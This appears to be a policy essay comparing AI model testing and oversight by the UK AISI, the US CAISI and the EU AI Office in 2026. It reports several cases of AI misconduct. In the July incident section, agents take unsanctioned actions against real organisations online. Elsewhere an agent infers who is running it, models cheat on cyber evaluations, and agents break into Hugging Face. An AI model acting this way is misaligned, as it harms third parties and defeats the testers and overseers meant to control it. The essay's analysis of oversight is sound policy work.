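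AISI has more influence over ministers. In late November, its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) said that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on AI companies or their critics for such a judgement.

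### Cheap tests understate what a model can do

In July 2026 AISI warned that many tests stop too early. Testers normally cap the number of tokens an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) can use, and record a failure if it hasn't finished by then. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when its researchers raised the cap.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on public software engineering tests by about 25%. A token limit cuts off long tasks first, because the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. No model finished the simulated company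 network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token cap used in a test greatly affects AISI's headline figures. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the higher cap. An official who saw only the results from the lower cap would underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it is improving. MLex's summary, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), points out that this error could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

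The warning applies most to tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as programming or hacking, because extra computing helps most there. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Scores can probably also be too high when models cheat, and in the same month the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

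This means the same public budget buys less assurance as models improve. AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on one range allowed up to a billion tokens, and a longer task would need more. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is stable. Token prices are also falling, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest test with only about $50 worth of tokens.

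That $50 result suggests that staff time may be a bigger expense than tokens. AISI had expected the test to stay useful for months, so its staff now have to design a harder one sooner than planned, and skilled people's time doesn't get cheaper the way computing does. A regulator with legal powers could charge developers for this work, as the NRC charges reactor applicants by the hour, but AISI depends on the Treasury and on whatever help companies choose to give.

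### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents working on a cyber challenge had begun acting against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 19 unsanctioned actions were found in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

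The agents did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common practice. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, mistakes in AISI's instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

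AISI had already had a sign that it needed tighter containment. In April its engineers reported that an agent in one of their test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of the people involved, despite some countermeasures.

AISI was frank about its mistakes in its review, but it was investigating itself. It said it would ask METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to carry out an independent review. In the meantime, it promised to restrict internet access unless a test needs it, to monitor tests while they run, and to design them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

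An evaluator needs secure facilities as well as skilled testers. It needs networks it can close off, staff or software watching every run as it happens, and a quick way to stop one. These measures cost money, and closing off the network can make a test less realistic because real attackers use the internet. Security also affects access, because a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off has to trust the recipient to contain it, as does everyone else on the internet. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers how to give outside evaluators access to models and manage the security risks.

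### When access depends on goodwill

Only legislation could give AISI a right to see models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The voluntary arrangement failed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request had little to do with AISI's work. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

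Anthropic appears to have been following this request when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI regained its access after 17 days, a short interruption but long enough for a company to release a model.

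Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that the request came in the same week that Burnham was at the United Nations promoting AISI for a leading role in AI safety. British officials played down the effect, but the episode showed that a foreign government could cut off AISI's supply of models with a request, even though AISI is the world's best-funded government body of its kind.

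### The missing British bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won but has not published a bill. A government update on AI in early September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. A general law of that kind would let someone demand access to a frontier model or delay its release only if it included clauses granting those powers, which the government has yet to write.

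Even a strong British law would have limits. The simplest version would make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It could have required OpenAI to wait for AISI's results before selling GPT-6.2 Astra there. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain. It would also be hard to apply to a model that an American company uses only inside its American offices.

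Some people want companies' cooperation with AISI to stay voluntary because they think companies tell a partner more than they would tell a regulator. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the range of models AISI can test, and Beaumont says developers keep coming back because the evaluations are rigorous. AISI also learns about companies' development methods and sometimes gets their help in switching off safeguards. If its findings could lead to a fine or a ban, company lawyers would probably insist on handing over only what the law required. American developers could also release models later, or not at all, in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU.

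This is a reasonable argument for keeping the testers friendly with the companies, but September showed that friendliness doesn't secure access when Washington objects. Nuclear inspectors also get candid information from plant employees, even though their agency can shut the plant. Britain could try to have both candour and legal power by keeping AISI as a technical adviser and letting another body require tests and delay releases. The companies would be somewhat less open, knowing that AISI's findings might reach that body. How much less is hard to predict, since AISI has never had such a body behind it.

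Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access to AI companies' models. They want it to support a British industry of private evaluators, partly through Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. The UK's accreditation service could certify firms that meet standards AISI helps to write. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to do more research on ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace what AI agents do. This research would make good use of AISI's skills, and they sensibly warn against spreading its technical staff across too many projects. But private evaluators would also need access to models, and without a change in the law they would have to ask the same companies for it.

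## The US federal government: voluntary testing and the White House accord

Most frontier developers are American companies, so the US government could require access to their models, while Britain has to ask for it. But Congress has never passed a statute that requires developers to submit models for testing. Federal oversight relies on voluntary agreements, an executive order, and laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

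### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), but the institute remained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, "super intelligence".

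CAISI's scientists and engineers test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The agency has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April 2026. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time.

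His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Reuters, *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*), but an official said the department had always seen Fall's appointment as temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

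Burns's dismissal may do more lasting damage than the vacancy. AISI recruited several of its leaders from the industry, and CAISI will find it hard to do the same if having worked for the wrong company rules a candidate out in Washington.

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a struggle over who should test models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to play a bigger part. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and called for it to get more money and responsibility. CAISI kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking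 why its reports had stopped, and CAISI had not resumed publishing them by November.

In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

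In November, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Neither official gave a name, and no example has emerged of anyone changing a finding. But with informal reporting and no published results, outsiders would find it very hard to tell if anyone had.

### What $10 million buys

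CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by AP's estimate. To estimate roughly how much testing that pays for, suppose CAISI spends $8 million on staff and $2 million on computing.

The NRC's budget comes to about $347,000 per full-time post, including offices and contractors. At that rate, $8 million would pay for 23 people at CAISI. At $250,000 per person, it would pay for 32. Either way, CAISI's whole staff would be less than a third the size of AISI's technical team.

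This estimate of computing costs assumes an average price of $10 per million tokens, though prices vary a lot between models. AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on one simulated network could use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000. The $2 million would then buy 200 tests of that size, or 20 for each of ten models. But a task that would take a person a week uses billions of tokens. Ten attempts at three billion tokens each would cost $300,000, and CAISI could afford six such tests a year.

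As at AISI, staff are probably a tighter limit than computing power, especially if companies give CAISI free use of their models. About 23 people would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the behaviour of autonomous agents for five companies that may each release several models a year. They would also have to keep the test systems secure, which AISI failed to do in July with a much larger team. CAISI could probably examine a few important models well, but it couldn't keep up with every new version.

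More money would not solve everything. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who opposes much AI licensing, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. If an agent books a flight, the usual test checks only whether the booking is right. To find out whether the agent did anything harmful along the way, testers have to examine every step.

### The executive order of June 2026

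Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from technology leaders, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had been his AI czar until recently (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

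The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
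3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The government gets 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often just say before its release. The public may have to wait longer. If a company only uses a model internally, the 30 days may never start.

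The order also defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to resist its developer's control, would fall outside the order if it was mediocre at hacking. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which had been testing for a wider set of dangers, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST.

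Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. So did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, though he told Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

The government finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, so outsiders don't know what standards a model has to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public might therefore never hear about a company that refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra,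 and called the process "productive".

### Whether companies now need approval

Lawyers who advise AI companies doubted from the start that the framework would be entirely optional in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary "in form" but describes the classified tests and the review period as substantial new machinery. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) says that taking part might become an industry norm. Some commentators now say that a company needs the government's approval before it releases a model.

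Their best evidence is what happened to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already launched the model when the Commerce Department sent it an export-control directive on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* reports that the department cited "national security authorities" and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone.

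The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses, similar to those in other widely available systems, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders would need to see the government's evidence to judge who is right.

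Anthropic sent people to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on the release of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Of the arrangements on record, this last promise comes closest to a pre-release review that a company could not easily refuse.

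OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to the government "picking the customers".

The government has forced one company to withdraw launched models and persuaded another to postpone a launch. Neither case involved a formal refusal under the June order. But the order's assurance about licences applies only to its own section on frontier models and does not affect export-control law. A developer that declines a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department may later suspend its model. Companies therefore have good reason to act as if they needed approval, although the law does not require it.

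Export controls are a poor substitute for a licensing law, even for someone who wants licensing. They restrict access by foreigners, so they would probably do little about a dangerous model that only American staff used inside an American company. They also don't specify in advance what a developer has to prove. During the Fable dispute, executives complained that they didn't know who in the government was making the decisions.

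### The White House accord

By September, AI agents had escaped their makers' control several times, most notoriously in the Hugging Face breach, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although CAISI tests its models.

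The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't hack into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
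- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord covers more than the June order. It includes biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and it applies while a company is still training a model. But it gives the government no role. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and nobody has to send them to CAISI. The companies also write the standards, in meetings among themselves.

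Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, since the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

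### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, but has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026).

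The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gives it until 12 February 2027 (120 days) to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, though the White House can extend its work or hand it to an agency. The Force will also review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. Officials said it would leave risk management mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

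At its first official meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report. The report will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and who controls a model and is accountable for what it does (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Sacks co-chairs the council. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips to most of the other signatories, also advises Trump on AI. These advisers know the industry well, but some of them would lose money if the government slowed it down.

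### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord set no deadlines when Trump and the companies signed it. Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some, which CNA (2026) quotes from the White House's statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for these controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

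These are modest targets. A company can meet the first by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit is months away. The statement doesn't specify what the auditor must be allowed to see, or what makes an auditor independent of a company that pays it. State laws deal with some of this. The date for the board committee's meeting is only an aim, although that meeting is the only step at which somebody would check whether the company had done the rest.

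Neither the accord nor the statement sets a penalty for missing a date. The White House could criticise a company publicly, or the Force could mention the failure in its February report. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be in legal trouble, though one that admitted it was late probably wouldn't be. The Commerce Department could use export controls against a model it considered dangerous, but it could have done that without the accord.

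### Speed, China and secrecy

The administration argues first that it can act faster than Congress. It finished the testing framework about two months after the June order, while a major law takes years, and it can revise the framework as models change without new legislation. Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing by any agency could delay new models and hinder innovation.

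This is an advantage of working without a statute, but the government has used it unpredictably. Anthropic had to keep Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had to change its launch plans, under rules neither company could have read beforehand. A law with a published test and a fixed deadline might well have delayed them less.

The second argument is competition with China. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the risks, particularly those from American adversaries, and being first would make it easier to deal with them. Trump has also argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. But the Fable suspension was itself a slowdown, and some technology executives and investors complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. If delays matter that much, companies need to know the conditions for release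 before they launch. A lead over China also does little to reduce the risk from a system that its own developer can't control.

Secrecy also has a security rationale. Publishing the NSA's tests could help attackers find out which models to steal or misuse, and developers might train their models to do well on the tests. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why the government can't name the companies that took part or publish a short summary of what it found. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview without helping attackers, and CAISI used to publish assessments too.

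Some people think that being closer to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That could possibly help, since an obscure office with $10 million has little influence. But critics fear that White House officials could soften its findings to please the industry. CAISI's director has no fixed term in law, and even a fixed term did not protect the NRC commissioner whom Trump dismissed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

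Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what government testers are for if companies are also building their own evaluation teams and hiring outside ones. One possible answer is that CAISI could check the auditors' work, as the NRC's inspectors check a plant's own records. CAISI would need the auditors' reports to do this, but the accord sends them only to the companies' boards.

Others want enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law one day, and several bills before Congress would give CAISI legal powers. The Super Intelligence Force is unlikely to press for such legislation in February, because its charter calls for improvements under the government's existing powers.

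## The European AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

The European Union has the legal powers that American and British testers lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a frontier developer to hand over documents, open its models to testing and withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine the developer. The Commission's AI Office in Brussels does this work, and about 40 of its staff deal with the most powerful models. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of enforcement to judge them by.

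### Which models the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build products on. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

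By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ and fall just short, though better data or methods might make it as capable as the larger one. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold too, and it can change the threshold as the technology improves. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

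The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, although nobody needs permission to start one.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also:

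- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, which the Commission says include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A developer can release a model in Europe without a licence or other prior approval, as long as it can show that it has met these duties.

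### From a letter to a fine

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence:

1. It can request documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
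3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second or third step, the office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure. This approach could suit AI because the developer usually knows more than the regulator about what would fix its model. But since the company proposes its own remedy, the office needs staff who can tell whether that remedy is too weak.

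The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the 3% is based on the preceding year's turnover, the fine is a weaker threat to a fast-growing AI company than that figure suggests. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion in that year could be fined at most €600 million, which would be 1% of its current turnover if it had tripled to €60 billion by the time of the decision.

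For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. He also describes a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that ignore requests for information or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to these offences as to the others.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks having to stop using a system until somebody proves it complies could hurt more than a single fine.

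### About 40 people for the most powerful models

A few months before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Other reports give slightly lower figures of 36 for the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 125 for the whole office in October (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

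AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. The existing unit is about that size, so AP may have counted current staff as new.

In December 2024 the office had only about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200. A later report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no law to enforce, so 160 doesn't seem excessive for an office that must also build cases that can survive a court challenge.

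Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. At least two people left the AI Office that year for AISI, which has fewer such constraints.

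The article put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that AISI started with. Some good people joined anyway, including researchers from Oxford and AISI and a former Google employee.

Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy but no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had the job, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

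### The scientific panel

In June 2026, the Commission announced that it had also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity and sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

The panel can start the enforcement process as well as advise on it. If a simple majority of its members (31 if all 60 vote) approves a "qualified alert" about a model, the AI Office can use its powers to request information, evaluate the model and require measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission still decides how to respond, but alerts are a useful protection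 against political pressure because they let people outside the Commission put a danger on record even if officials would rather wait.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission. The office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, which gives it access to skills it struggles to hire. But most of these experts have other jobs, so they can't easily watch a developer every day, as the NRC's resident inspectors do with a reactor.

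### How the Code of Practice came about

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't describe the tests in detail. A voluntary Code of Practice describes them more fully. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must show the Commission that they meet the same duties in another way.

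Independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the encyclopaedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The Commission received the final text in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began to apply.

A thousand participants is a lot for a technical document, but the number doesn't show whose comments changed the text. Large developers presumably had an advantage because they could threaten not to sign, while civil-society groups could only argue their case. The Commission needed the developers to sign, because a voluntary code that the leading companies ignored would have been nearly worthless.

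Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta refused. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it objected more to other parts of the Code than to the rules on catastrophic risk. By mid-September 2025 the Code had 27 signatories.

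Meta still has to obey the Act. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that those that don't should expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail. Christoph points out that other companies would have a real reason to sign if the office visibly treated the two groups differently.

After the Code was finished but before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that they wanted to be heard before the first decisions. She thought regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. According to Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir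 världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against spending all the office's effort on hacking and loss of control, because which risks matter should not be judged by headlines.

Some of the pressure came from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies and complained about Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About three weeks after its powers began, the office sent its first requests for information, much as the letter had urged, but it may well have planned to do so anyway.

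People with relevant information can now also report directly to the office. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Members of the public also have a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, which include all the rules on systemic risk.

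### What the Omnibus delayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used where a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as in recruitment or credit scoring. Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over their developers. It also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material.

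The delay supports a common objection to the Act, that Europe legislates before anyone has written the technical standards companies need to comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported in September 2025 that Virkkunen opposed a delay and was telling the standard-setters to be ready, but the Commission proposed a delay two months later. For frontier models, the Code made it possible to begin without waiting for formal standards. That was sensible, although it doesn't help where scientists haven't yet invented the necessary tests.

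The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model, such as an OpenAI chatbot that runs on OpenAI's own model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It makes sense for one regulator to oversee both a model and the system built on it, but this adds to the workload of the same small office.

### Enforcement so far

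The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably better because his firm represents model developers in the EU.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and how the developers monitor models after release. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office.

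The office called its letter a "simple request for information". A company need not answer a simple request when the office is investigating AI systems. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

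On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company therefore faces an order or a fine yet, more than four months after disclosing the incidents.

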